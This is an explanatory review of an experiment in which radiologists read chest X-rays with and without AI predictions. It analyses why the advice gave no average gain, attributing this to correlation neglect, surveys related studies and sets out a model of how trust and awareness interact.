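In theory, an AI's advice can make the person who uses it less accurate, and experiments can test whether this happens to people who diagnose for a living. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They first released the study in July 2023 as a working paper, without peer review. The results below come from the revised version dated 12 August 2026.

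### Four versions of a case, three designs

The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. Agarwal and colleagues made four versions of each case for the radiologists: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both.

For each patient, the radiologist used a slider to estimate the probability of each disease or abnormality and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results are about two broad conditions, airspace opacity (in which something other than air fills part of the lung) and an abnormality of the heart or of the space between the lungs.

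The 227 radiologists took part in one of three designs.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | What they read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each version, no patient twice | No radiologist reads the same case both ways |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four versions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart | She may remember the case |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient without the AI, then every patient again with it | A second look may change her answer anyway |

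Design 1 can measure the average effect because it randomizes which patients a radiologist reads with the AI, but it can't show how the AI changed her mind about a particular patient. Agarwal and colleagues needed her opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI to measure that. Another radiologist's opinion would be a poor substitute, because radiologists differ a great deal in skill.

The two-week gap in Design 2 was meant to let memories fade, and it seems to have worked. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Design 3 doesn't depend on forgetting, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. In the other two designs, however, practice made radiologists faster without making them more accurate.

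The participants in Designs 1 and 3 worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals and clinics. Those in Design 2 were staff radiologists at VinMec, a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools for radiology before. They seem to have taken the task seriously. When they had the patient's history but not the AI's prediction, they disagreed with the study's standard of correctness in about 19% of cases for the two main conditions, as often as the radiologists who originally read these X-rays at Stanford.

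Randomly chosen participants in Designs 1 and 3 could win a $120 bonus for accuracy. Their chance of winning fell as their average squared error rose, so reporting their honest best estimate gave them the best chance. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. Enke and Zimmermann's students also made the same error when the stakes tripled.

### What the radiologists knew about the AI

Before starting, participants read how the Stanford researchers had developed the AI and how its accuracy compared with radiologists'. They also looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions beside them. The instructions stated that the AI used only the X-ray. Participants could begin only after answering every control question correctly, including one about whether the AI's predictions also drew on the clinical history.

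These radiologists therefore knew more about the AI they were using than most users do. But nobody could tell them how much of its prediction came from features they had already noticed, whereas Enke and Zimmermann's participants had a diagram showing the exact overlap. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

### Five specialists in place of the truth

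To score the answers, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know which patients had which conditions. Most chest conditions have no definitive test. When there is one, doctors tend to order it only after a radiologist suspects the condition, so the patients with test results are not typical.

The study instead used a diagnostic standard set by five radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, all chest specialists with at least ten years' experience. They read all 324 cases with the clinical history but without the AI. A condition counts as present if the average of their five probabilities is above 50%. By this standard, each of the two main conditions was present in about 15% of patients on average.

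Agarwal and colleagues measure accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five specialists. They accept that this standard can be wrong. If the AI picked up something that all five had missed, a radiologist who correctly followed it would be scored as less accurate. But they argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the pooled opinion of several experts, and point out that the US Food and Drug Administration often relies on similar standards when it assesses medical AI.

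They also repeated the analysis with other standards. The last column of the table covers cases without the clinical history, and a positive number there means that the AI moved radiologists' reports further from the standard.

| Standard | Share of radiologists less accurate than the AI | Change with the AI, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average above 50% (main standard) | 78% | +0.3 (0.4) |
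| The same, only cases where the specialists were clearly on one side of 50% | 61% | +0.7 (0.4) |
| Specialists' average above 30% | 78% | −0.1 (0.4) |
| Specialists' average probability, without a cut-off | – | −0.6 (0.3) |
| Other participants' average above 50%, with history | 43% | +0.8 (0.4) |
| Other participants' average above 50%, X-ray alone | 48% | +1.9 (0.4) |

The finding that AI predictions produced no large average gain is well supported, since the most favourable standard shows an improvement of 0.6 points and the least favourable shows a clear loss. The claim that the AI is better than most radiologists is less certain, because it does not hold when the other participants set the standard. That standard may be unfair to the AI, since it treats any habit that most participants share as correct. But the specialists may also share habits, and no one can check either group against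 the truth.

### How good the AI was

When a condition is rare, the share of correct answers is a poor measure of skill. Someone who said both main conditions were absent in every patient would agree with the standard about 85% of the time without looking at an X-ray.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of ill patients and what share of healthy patients score above it. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of illness at 70% and 40% for two ill patients, and at 50% and 10% for two healthy ones. She ranks three of the four possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient correctly, so her AUC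 is 0.75.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. It did better than 89% of the radiologists at detecting a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), but better than only 43% at detecting air outside the lung (pneumothorax).

The radiologists still knew things that the AI did not. When Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine a radiologist's unaided report with the AI's prediction, the AUC rose to 0.88. So most radiologists could have improved by copying the AI, and improved more by correctly combining its prediction with their own opinion.

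### No gain on average

The radiologists paid attention to the AI. Without its advice, their probabilities differed from the AI's by an average of 21 percentage points, and with it the gap shrank by 18.3%. But their probabilities came no closer to the diagnostic standard. Their average distance from it was 22.6 points with the X-ray alone and 0.3 points greater with the AI. The estimate is precise enough to make an average improvement of much more than half a point unlikely. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

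The clinical history did help, reducing the distance from the standard by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. The effect was small, but it shows that the participants could use extra information. The AI also lacked this history, which gives a hospital some reason to keep a radiologist involved.

People can move towards a more accurate adviser without becoming more accurate themselves. Suppose a radiologist assesses two healthy patients. For the first, she estimates a 30% chance of disease and the AI predicts 5%, so she lowers her estimate to 25%, five points closer to the truth. For the second, she estimates 5% and the AI predicts 30%, so she raises her estimate to 10%, five points further from the truth. She moves a fifth of the way towards the AI's prediction both times, but her average distance from the truth is unchanged.

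### Gains and losses behind the average

When the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, its advice brought the radiologists closer to the standard. When its prediction was between 20% and 60%, their probability estimates and treatment recommendations were both worse with the advice than without it. Between 60% and 80%, they seemed to do better with the advice, but there were too few such cases to be sure.

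The losses in the middle range are more informative than the average because, by Good's theorem, someone who combined the evidence correctly should not expect to do worse in any range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to radiologists neglecting the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's.

They also grouped the cases by what the radiologists had said without the AI. Its advice helped radiologists who had been unsure and did harm when they had been confident that the condition was absent. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray varies from one reading to the next. A radiologist who is unusually sure the first time, and happens to be right, will probably be less sure the second time with or without an AI. This can make the advice look harmful to confident radiologists and helpful to unsure ones. Grouping by the AI's prediction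 avoids the problem, because the prediction does not depend on how the radiologist read the image that day.

Large errors by the AI also misled radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 participants from the same experiment across 15 diagnostic tasks. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, its advice brought radiologists 0.7 points closer to that average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, its advice moved them 16.8 points further away, so they evidently could not always tell when a prediction was bad.

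The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high made the radiologists' reports worse by 2.9 points, while predictions that were too low by the same amount improved them by 2.7 points. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these figures, because the AI's errors are related to how likely the condition was and to what the radiologist already thought.

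### Who gained from the AI

For the two main conditions, 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. This figure alone does not show that the AI helps some radiologists more than others, because even if the AI had no effect on anyone, about half of them would appear more accurate with it by chance.

Yu and colleagues adjusted their estimates for chance and still found real differences between radiologists. The half with the larger effects improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by an average of 0.36 points. These changes are modest, but the average error without the AI was only about 6 points for the best radiologist and 14 for the worst.

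A hospital would want to know in advance which radiologists will gain more from AI predictions. Yu and colleagues tried to predict this from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools. None of the three predicted it well. When they combined all three, the radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09.

Radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much the AI helped them either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on separate cases, the relationship between them was not statistically significant. When both were measured on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about a third of a point of improvement, but this analysis is misleading because a radiologist who happened to read those cases badly would seem both unskilled and greatly helped. The radiologists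 who were better without the AI were generally still better with it.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a clearer pattern by adding a second trait, how well radiologists knew their own accuracy. For all 227 radiologists, he compared how often each was right without the AI with how confident she was on average. If two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, but one is 91% confident on average and the other 98%, their gaps are one point and eight points. The first has a better idea of her own accuracy.

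Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI, by 0.49 percentage points per standard deviation. Among radiologists with similar gaps, those who were less accurate on their own gained more, by 0.69 points per standard deviation.

This makes sense if using advice well depends on knowing when one is likely to be wrong, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Confidence and accuracy can match on average even if a person has no idea which of her answers are wrong. The size of the gap was predictive only when Martin also took accuracy into account, and the result was not statistically significant with some other measures of the gap. He had not preregistered the analysis. The data also cannot show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use an AI.

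Martin's figures include a small average gain in accuracy, which is compatible with the results of Agarwal and colleagues because the two measures differ. Over 15 diagnostic tasks, accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61%, or about one more correct answer in every 190. Martin counted an answer as correct if the radiologist and the specialists were on the same side of 50%. If a radiologist raised her probability of disease for a healthy patient from 10% to 30%, Martin's measure would not change, but the measure of Agarwal and colleagues would worsen by 20 percentage points. Accuracy can therefore rise through small improvements near the 50% line even if reports are no closer to the standard overall.

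### Does the result hold for newer AI?

The AI in this experiment was a 2019 image model that gave no explanations. More accurate systems might produce a different average. Later studies of radiologists and other readers have had mixed results, and many are small.

Some studies found clear gains. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, all six groups of readers, from a board-certified radiologist to junior radiographers, had a higher AUC with the AI. But on one X-ray, some junior radiographers mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax despite the AI's prediction.

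*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, found that AI assistance raised the accuracy of junior residents from 75.8% to 78.9% and of senior residents from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants' accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.9%, a change small enough to be due to chance. A significant gain among residents and a smaller, uncertain gain among consultants do not establish that the groups differ. The results therefore do not show that AI helps beginners but not experts, which would contradict what Yu and colleagues found.

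Other studies are more consistent with the average of zero. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement on any measure when junior or senior radiologists had AI assistance.

Radiologists can also keep missing cases that a strong AI detects. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on X-rays of children who might have a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI caught 81.7% of the cases, while the radiologists caught 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. Their overall performance still improved because they raised fewer false alarms. The share of healthy children they correctly cleared rose from 77.1% to 93.0%, mostly because one radiologist who had raised far too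 many alarms became more careful.

Readers show a similar reluctance in the number of abnormalities they report. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, the software marked 730 findings on a set of X-rays and a senior radiologist reported 600. With the software's help, one young radiologist's count rose from 406 to 449 and another's from 452 to 502. Both came closer to the senior radiologist's total, but the counts do not show whether the added findings were correct.

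The harm from wrong predictions also appears outside chest X-rays. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in the journal *Radiology* with 60 mammograms. When the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists working without it had a 32% higher detection rate than those who used it. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, so the study is informative about AI failures but not about the average effect of AI in a clinic.

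Language models add another complication because they can generate arguments for their answers. In a study by Song and colleagues, ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with advice from a language model. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, the researchers think expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong explanations.

In everyday practice, people may also change how they use an AI over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as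 carefully. The rate of agreement is consistent with both explanations.

The average effect of zero therefore should not be generalized to every AI radiologists now use. But a better average effect with a newer system would not show that its users had stopped double counting, because in Amin and colleagues' model, an accurate enough AI can help even people who ignore the overlap between its information and their own.

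## How the radiologists' error was identified

The radiologists' losses when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60% show that they combined the evidence incorrectly. They may have trusted the AI too much or treated its prediction as independent of their own opinion. To distinguish between these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues worked out what radiologists would report under different assumptions and compared this with what the radiologists had actually reported.

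### The updating equation

The analysis estimates the weights *b* and *d*, whose correct values are both 1, in an equation from the economist David Grether:

reported log odds = *b* × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × (radiologist's own log odds)

The left side is the radiologist's report when she can see the AI's prediction. Her own log odds come from her report on the same patient when she can't see the prediction.

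A radiologist who neglects the overlap uses the likelihood ratio for someone who has seen nothing of the patient:

log ratio, neglecting overlap = log odds given the AI's prediction alone − log odds at the base rate

Here the base rate is the share of all patients who have the condition. A radiologist who allows for the overlap uses what the prediction adds to her own opinion:

log ratio, allowing for overlap = log odds given her opinion and the AI's prediction − her own log odds

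The two ratios are equal if her opinion and the AI's prediction are conditionally independent. Otherwise they can differ in size and even in sign.

### One patient, several answers

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. For one patient, the radiologist puts the probability at 40% and the AI puts it at 30%. Suppose also that the AI's predictions are accurate, so 30% of patients who get this prediction have the condition.

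For someone who knew only the 10% base rate, the AI's prediction of 30% would be evidence for the condition, raising the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If the radiologist treats the prediction as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she multiplies her own odds of 2:3 by 3.9 and arrives at 72%, far above both her initial 40% and the AI's 30%.

That is the right answer if her 40% comes from evidence the AI did not have, such as the patient's history. But if it comes entirely from an opacity that the AI's prediction also reflects, she should lower her estimate to 30%. The opacity alone would justify 40%, so something else in the image must have lowered the AI's figure. In this case, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64 for her, so it is evidence against the condition.

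The weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated give less extreme answers, but the direction still depends on whether she allows for the overlap.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's 30% | *b* | *d* | Her final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence, with full weight | 1 | 1 | 72% |
| As independent evidence, with the estimated weights | 0.26 | 0.88 | 50% |
| As already including her evidence, with full weight | 1 | 1 | 30% |
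| As already including her evidence, with the weights estimated on the assumption that radiologists allow for overlap | 0.53 | 1.02 | 34% |

A radiologist who neglects the overlap therefore raises their estimate from 40%, while one who allows for it lowers theirs. Because the two assumptions predict opposite changes in cases like this, data on real radiologists can help distinguish between them.

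### When each error can do harm

Agarwal and colleagues prove two propositions about which errors can make AI advice harmful. One is that giving the AI too little weight never leads to a worse decision if the radiologist allows for the overlap.

This guarantee requires *d* to be exactly 1, because a lower *d* moves her reported probability towards 50% whatever the AI predicts. Suppose she recommends treatment above a probability of one third, her own estimate is 32%, and she learns nothing new from the AI's prediction. With a *d* of 0.88, she reports 34% and switches to recommending treatment. With the estimated weights, this can only happen if her own estimate is within about three percentage points of one third.

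According to the other proposition, neglecting overlap can do harm at any positive weight. Suppose the radiologist in the example recommends treatment above 45%. At 40% she does not recommend it, nor would she at the correct figure of 30%. With the estimated weights, neglecting the overlap takes her to 50%, so she recommends treatment, even though she has given the AI only about a quarter of its supposed weight. Less trust only makes such errors rarer.

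### Were the two opinions dependent?

Radiologists can only neglect a dependence between their opinions and the AI's predictions if one exists, so Agarwal and colleagues checked for one in the reports made without AI. They separated the cases by whether the diagnostic standard counted the condition as present or absent. If the radiologists' opinions and the AI's predictions were conditionally independent, the average probability the radiologists gave the condition within each group would be the same whether the AI's prediction was high or low. Instead, it rose with the AI's prediction in both groups, although these radiologists could not see the prediction.

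The same data show that the radiologists had information the AI lacked. Among cases with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities when the condition was present than when it was absent.

Shared evidence is a natural explanation for the dependence, since the radiologists and the AI read the same X-ray. But some of the dependence may come from the way the diagnostic standard turns the specialists' probabilities into a yes or no. The condition counts as absent whether the specialists' average probability is 45% or 2%. Both the radiologists and the AI would probably give the 45% case a higher probability than the 2% case, even if they noticed different things in the image. Ignoring this dependence would be signal dependence neglect, although it would not be simple double counting.

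### Estimating what a correct reasoner would believe

To estimate *b* and *d*, Agarwal and colleagues used only Designs 2 and 3, in which radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI. This gave them 68 radiologists and 11,420 pairs of reports on the two main conditions.

The calculation uses the radiologist's report without the AI to measure what she knew. It treats any probability below 5% as 5% and any above 95% as 95%, because the log odds of 0% and 100% are infinite.

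The correct probability given both the radiologist's opinion and the AI's prediction was harder to find. Agarwal and colleagues estimated it with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each reducing the errors of those before it. They trained the trees to predict the diagnostic standard from the AI's predictions, the radiologist's unaided probabilities and her identity, because one radiologist's 40% may mean something different from another's. They used separate trees for each condition, and for reports with and without the clinical history.

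A flexible method like this can memorise particular patients, so the researchers divided the patients into 20 groups and made predictions for each group using trees trained only on the other 19. They used the same groups to choose the trees' settings, which they acknowledge may have made the predictions slightly too good.

Another difficulty is that a radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on different days. Suppose she says 40% without the AI because she is unusually worried that day, when she would normally say 30%. Her later report with the AI will not reflect that day's worry, so comparing the two reports directly would make her seem to give her own opinion less weight than she does.

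Agarwal and colleagues address a radiologist's momentary error by using instruments, which are variables related to what she knew but not to that error. Their main instruments come from other radiologists' reports on the same case. If the others were also worried, the cause is probably something in the case itself. The full set is the AI's log odds, the other radiologists' average log odds, two averages of the estimated likelihood ratio for those radiologists, and a constant.

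They then chose *b* and *d* so that the part the equation left unexplained was as unrelated as possible to the five instruments. Two weights generally cannot make it unrelated to all five unless the model is right. The J-statistic measures how far the model falls short of this, so a lower value means a better fit.

### Which assumption fits best

Agarwal and colleagues compared three assumptions about what radiologists take into account. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

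| What the radiologist allows for | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she treats the AI's prediction as independent of her opinion | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.01) | 3.25 |
| Her own opinion about the same condition | 0.25 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.01) | 32.22 |
| Her own opinions and the AI's predictions about all the patient's conditions | 0.53 (0.05) | 1.02 (0.01) | 29.27 |

Neglect fits much better than either alternative. A model-comparison test rejects both alternatives in favour of neglect, with p-values below 0.001, but shows no significant difference between the two.

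The AI gets much less weight than the radiologist's own opinion in every row, so the evidence for automation neglect does not depend on which assumption is right. With a *b* of 0.26, a prediction that seems to multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only about 1.6. These weights describe a typical radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated them for each radiologist separately, and the results varied but centred on similar values.

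The direction of the radiologists' revisions is also evidence of correlation neglect. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it. Correct reasoners would have lowered their average probability, as would radiologists who underweighted the AI but allowed for the overlap. Only the neglect model reproduces both the rise and the loss of accuracy that came with it.

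Several variations of the analysis select the same model. The J-statistics in this table can be compared within a row but not between rows, and the weights are from the neglect model.

| Analysis | *b* | *d* | J: neglect | J: allows for same condition | J: allows for all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main conditions | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 | 32.22 | 29.27 |
| All conditions with an AI prediction | 0.26 | 1.07 | 7.36 | 31.76 | 32.62 |
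| Whether the X-ray is abnormal overall | 0.24 | 0.89 | 2.97 | 7.86 | 7.22 |
| Two main conditions, radiologists' own reports recalibrated | 0.60 | 0.64 | 93.22 | 551.42 | 419.87 |

In the November 2025 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees, instead of boosted trees. The J-statistics were 1.62, 29.38 and 28.39, which again strongly favoured neglect, and the weights were almost identical to those in the current version.

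In the recalibrated analysis, the researchers replaced each unaided probability with an estimate of how often the condition was present when that radiologist gave such a figure. Neglect still fits best, but *b* and *d* are almost equal, so this analysis gives little evidence that radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own opinion. The finding that they ignored the dependence therefore seems more reliable than the exact estimates of the weights.

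### A test on three groups of cases

The theory also predicts which cases the AI should make better or worse. For each unaided report, Agarwal and colleagues compared the likelihood ratio that neglects the dependence with the one that allows for it. This gave them three groups:

- In 25.1% of cases, both ratios point in the same direction and the neglectful one is no stronger than the correct one. A radiologist who neglects the dependence moves the right way without going too far, so the AI should help.
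- In 52.4% of cases, both ratios point in the same direction but the neglectful one is stronger. She may go too far, so the AI could help or harm.
- In 22.5% of cases, the ratios point in opposite directions. She moves the wrong way, so the AI should harm. The patient with estimates of 40% and 30% belongs here if the AI's prediction already includes everything the radiologist knew.

The table shows how the AI changed the distance between the reported probability and the diagnostic standard, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

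| What neglect predicts | Observed change | Correct reasoner | Neglect model | Underweights the AI but allows for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps | −9.5 | −20.8 | −1.8 | −14.3 |
| Could go either way | +3.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| AI harms | +4.2 | −8.5 | +2.3 | −6.0 |

In the group where correlation neglect predicts that the AI does harm, radiologists' reports were 4.2 points further from the standard with the AI (standard error 0.9). Someone who only underweighted the AI would have improved by 6.0 points. The observed gains and losses, weighted by group size, nearly cancel, leaving a loss of about 0.2 points.

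The neglect model correctly predicts the direction of all three changes but understates their size. Where the AI helped, the neglect model predicts less than a fifth of the observed improvement, and the model without neglect is closer to the observed figure. Variation between readings may explain part of the gap. The grouping depends on the radiologist's unaided report, so unusually good or bad first readings could exaggerate the apparent gains and losses. The test is therefore good evidence of the error's direction but weaker evidence of its size.

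### Objections and replies

Agarwal and colleagues registered their experiment in advance but not the procedure for estimating and comparing the models. Researchers who choose a method after seeing the data may settle, even unintentionally, on one that gives a clear answer. The authors reply that their analysis of all the conditions with AI predictions, a set they had named in their plan, also favours neglect. Martin cites a public collection of data from this research, Collab-CXR, on the Open Science Framework, a data-sharing site for researchers.

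A more technical objection is that the estimate of the correct probability assumes that, given the true state, the radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything she knew that is related to the AI's prediction. Consider two radiologists who both say 40%, one because of an opacity and the other because of the patient's history. If the AI gives 30%, the correct answer could be 30% for the one who relied on the opacity and 72% for the one who relied on the history, but a method that uses only their reported 40% cannot distinguish the two cases.

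This problem could unfairly favour the neglect model. The neglectful ratio requires knowing only what the AI's prediction means by itself. The ratio that allows for dependence also requires a good measure of the radiologist's knowledge, so a model of careful radiologists might fit badly because that measure is poor. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the problem by using each radiologist's reports on all the patient's conditions and by separating reports with and without the clinical history. They also argue that random errors in the trees' estimates should not bias the weights, but this argument does not cover evidence that the reports systematically leave out. However, the loss of accuracy in the middle range of AI predictions is a direct experimental result and does not depend on the measure of the radiologists' knowledge.

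The equation might also be wrong, since it assumes that people add weighted evidence on the log-odds scale. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted a more flexible version with squared terms. Its boundary between recommending treatment and not recommending it was close to the simpler equation's.

The neglect model fits the reports better than a simple rule, such as reporting the higher of the radiologist's own probability and the AI's. Radiologists might follow that rule because they fear being held liable for a missed diagnosis. Under it, the AI could never lower a report, but radiologists lowered their probabilities on average when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and this improved their accuracy.

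Averaging is harder to rule out. A radiologist who thinks a healthy patient has a 5% chance of disease and sees an AI prediction of 40% would report 22.5%, so averaging can also raise the reported probability and reduce accuracy in the middle range. Agarwal and colleagues named this rule as an alternative in the November 2025 version and cited the flexible equation as evidence against it. Their reasoning is partly convincing, because averaging would produce a sharply curved boundary. If the radiologist treats patients whose probability of disease is above one third, an AI prediction above 67% would always lead her to treat, however sure she was that the patient was healthy. The patient with estimates of 40% and 30% would be a more direct test, since averaging gives 35% and the neglect model gives 50%.

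Even if the radiologists were averaging their estimates with the AI's, they would be ignoring dependence, because they would average whether or not the AI had used their evidence. The neglect model describes the pattern in their reports, but it doesn't show that they had likelihood ratios in mind.

Finally, the radiologists may have reasoned correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on this. Of the 104 participants who commented on the AI in their survey, only two seemed confused about it, according to a language model that classified the comments. This is limited evidence, because a radiologist can understand what the AI does without knowing how closely its errors resemble hers.

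Radiologists may also have misunderstood the AI's numbers. Its predictions averaged about 31% in Design 1, but only about 15% of cases were positive for the two main conditions under the diagnostic standard. If both figures cover the same conditions, the predictions were too high on average. One control question asked whether a prediction of 80% meant that the AI predicted 80 out of 100 cases would have the condition, which may have encouraged participants to take the numbers at face value. That could explain some of the harm in the middle range even if radiologists did not neglect dependence.

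### How this differs from the container task

Enke and Zimmermann created the overlap themselves, so they did not need to estimate it. Agarwal and colleagues could not change what an X-ray showed or remove the features that the AI and the radiologist had both used. They also had no equally accurate second AI that was independent of the radiologists' opinions. Their evidence comes from a more realistic setting, but it depends on a statistical model of what the radiologists should have believed.

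Unlike Enke and Zimmermann, who used χ, they also did not measure how much of the dependence each radiologist ignored. They compared a model of complete neglect with two models that allowed for the dependence in full, one for a single condition and one for all conditions. A group that allowed for a small part of the dependence might still fit the neglect model best, so the result does not establish that neglect was complete.

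The correct answer was also much harder to find than in the container task, where simple arithmetic was enough. The benchmark for the radiologists came from trees that were each trained on 7,625 observations labelled with the specialists' verdicts. The radiologists had 50 example X-rays, too few to learn the same dependence from, however carefully they reasoned.

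## How trust in the AI changes the damage

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its apparent weight and also treated it as independent of their own. The first error gives the AI's evidence too little influence, while the second, double counting, gives it too much. If the two offset each other, correcting only one could make decisions worse. Kong and colleagues use a model to show when this happens.

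### Awareness and trust

A worker chooses between two answers that are equally likely at the start. She and the AI each hold some cues from a common pool, and each side's cues add up to log odds in favour of one answer. Capability, written τH for the worker and τA for the AI, is the strength of this evidence and is proportional to the number of cues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has, as in the squared-error model of Amin and colleagues.

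Two more numbers describe how she combines the evidence. Awareness, α (alpha), is the fraction of the overlap that she perceives. At 1 she sees all of it, and at 0 she neglects it completely, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to Enke and Zimmermann's χ. Trust, β (beta), then multiplies the weight she gives the AI's evidence. At 1 she applies no discount, and at 0.5 she halves the weight. The resulting weights are

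weight on her own evidence = (τH − αλτA) / (τH − α²λ²τA)

weight on the AI's evidence = β × τH(1 − αλ) / (τH − α²λ²τA)

Suppose she and the AI are equally capable, the overlap is 0.8 and she has full trust. With full awareness, both weights are 0.56. With half awareness they are 0.71, and with none they are 1.

In this model, trust below 1 means that the worker treats the AI's probabilities as exaggerated, not that she has a low opinion of its ability. A weak AI that reports calibrated probabilities will report figures close to 50%, so she has no reason to shrink them further.

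### When the AI helps and when it harms

A worker who neglects the overlap completely adds β times the AI's log odds to her own. On average this sum favours the right answer by τH + βτA. Her accuracy depends on the average divided by the standard deviation:

*r* = (τH + βτA) / √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA))

The last term in the denominator comes from the shared cues, whose errors she counts twice. The probability that she decides correctly is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *r*. For the worker alone *r* is √(τH/2), and for the AI alone it is √(τA/2).

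Comparing her *r* with and without the AI, squaring both and cancelling what they share shows that the AI harms her when

τA < τH × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

The right side is positive only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. The same steps show that the AI alone is more accurate than the assisted worker when

τA > τH × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

Between these limits, the worker with the AI does better than either alone.

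In a hypothetical example, the worker has 100 cues with a capability of 0.01 each, so she is right 76.0% of the time on her own. The overlap is 0.8. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions with five different AIs.

| AI's cues (already the worker's) | AI alone | Neglects overlap, trust 0.25 | Neglects overlap, trust 0.5 | Neglects overlap, trust 1 | Neglects overlap, trust 2 | Correct reasoner |
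|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (4) | 56.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| 25 (20) | 63.8 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| 50 (40) | 69.1 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| 100 (80) | 76.0 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| 125 (100) | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.5 |

If she fully trusts the AI, its advice makes her less accurate when it has fewer than 60 cues. When it has more than about 116, it should work alone because it is more accurate without her. The AI with 25 cues lowers her accuracy from 76.0% to 75.4%. The AI with 100 cues is as accurate as she is, and together they reach 77.2%. The AI with 125 cues has all of her evidence and more, so adding her judgment lowers its accuracy from 78.5% to 78.0%.

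### Why a better AI can lower accuracy

If the worker's employer replaces the AI that has five cues with the one that has 25, the AI's accuracy rises from 56% to 64%. But if the worker fully trusts the AI, the worker's accuracy falls from 75.8% to 75.4%.

As in the squared-error model, an AI that repeats a few of her cues makes her evidence lopsided, and the evidence becomes more balanced as the AI repeats more of them. Her accuracy is lowest when the AI has about 23 cues and returns to 76.0% when it has 60.

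Making an AI more capable can therefore make a worker less accurate, but only while the AI is weak. With full trust, accuracy stops falling before the AI reaches a third of the worker's capability. The loss is also small for this worker, at most 1.3 percentage points at full trust even with complete overlap, although it would be larger if she trusted the AI too much.

Kong and colleagues prove that if an AI fails to make a correlation-neglecting worker more accurate when the starting odds are even, it also fails when they are uneven, as with a rare disease.

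### How low trust offsets double counting

In the table, a worker who neglects overlap does as well as the correct reasoner with the AI that has 25 cues, provided that her trust is 0.25. With even starting odds, her decision depends only on the ratio between her two weights, and a discount on the AI can bring that ratio to the correct value. Dividing one correct weight by the other gives the level of trust that does so:

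β = (1 − λ) / (1 − λτA/τH)

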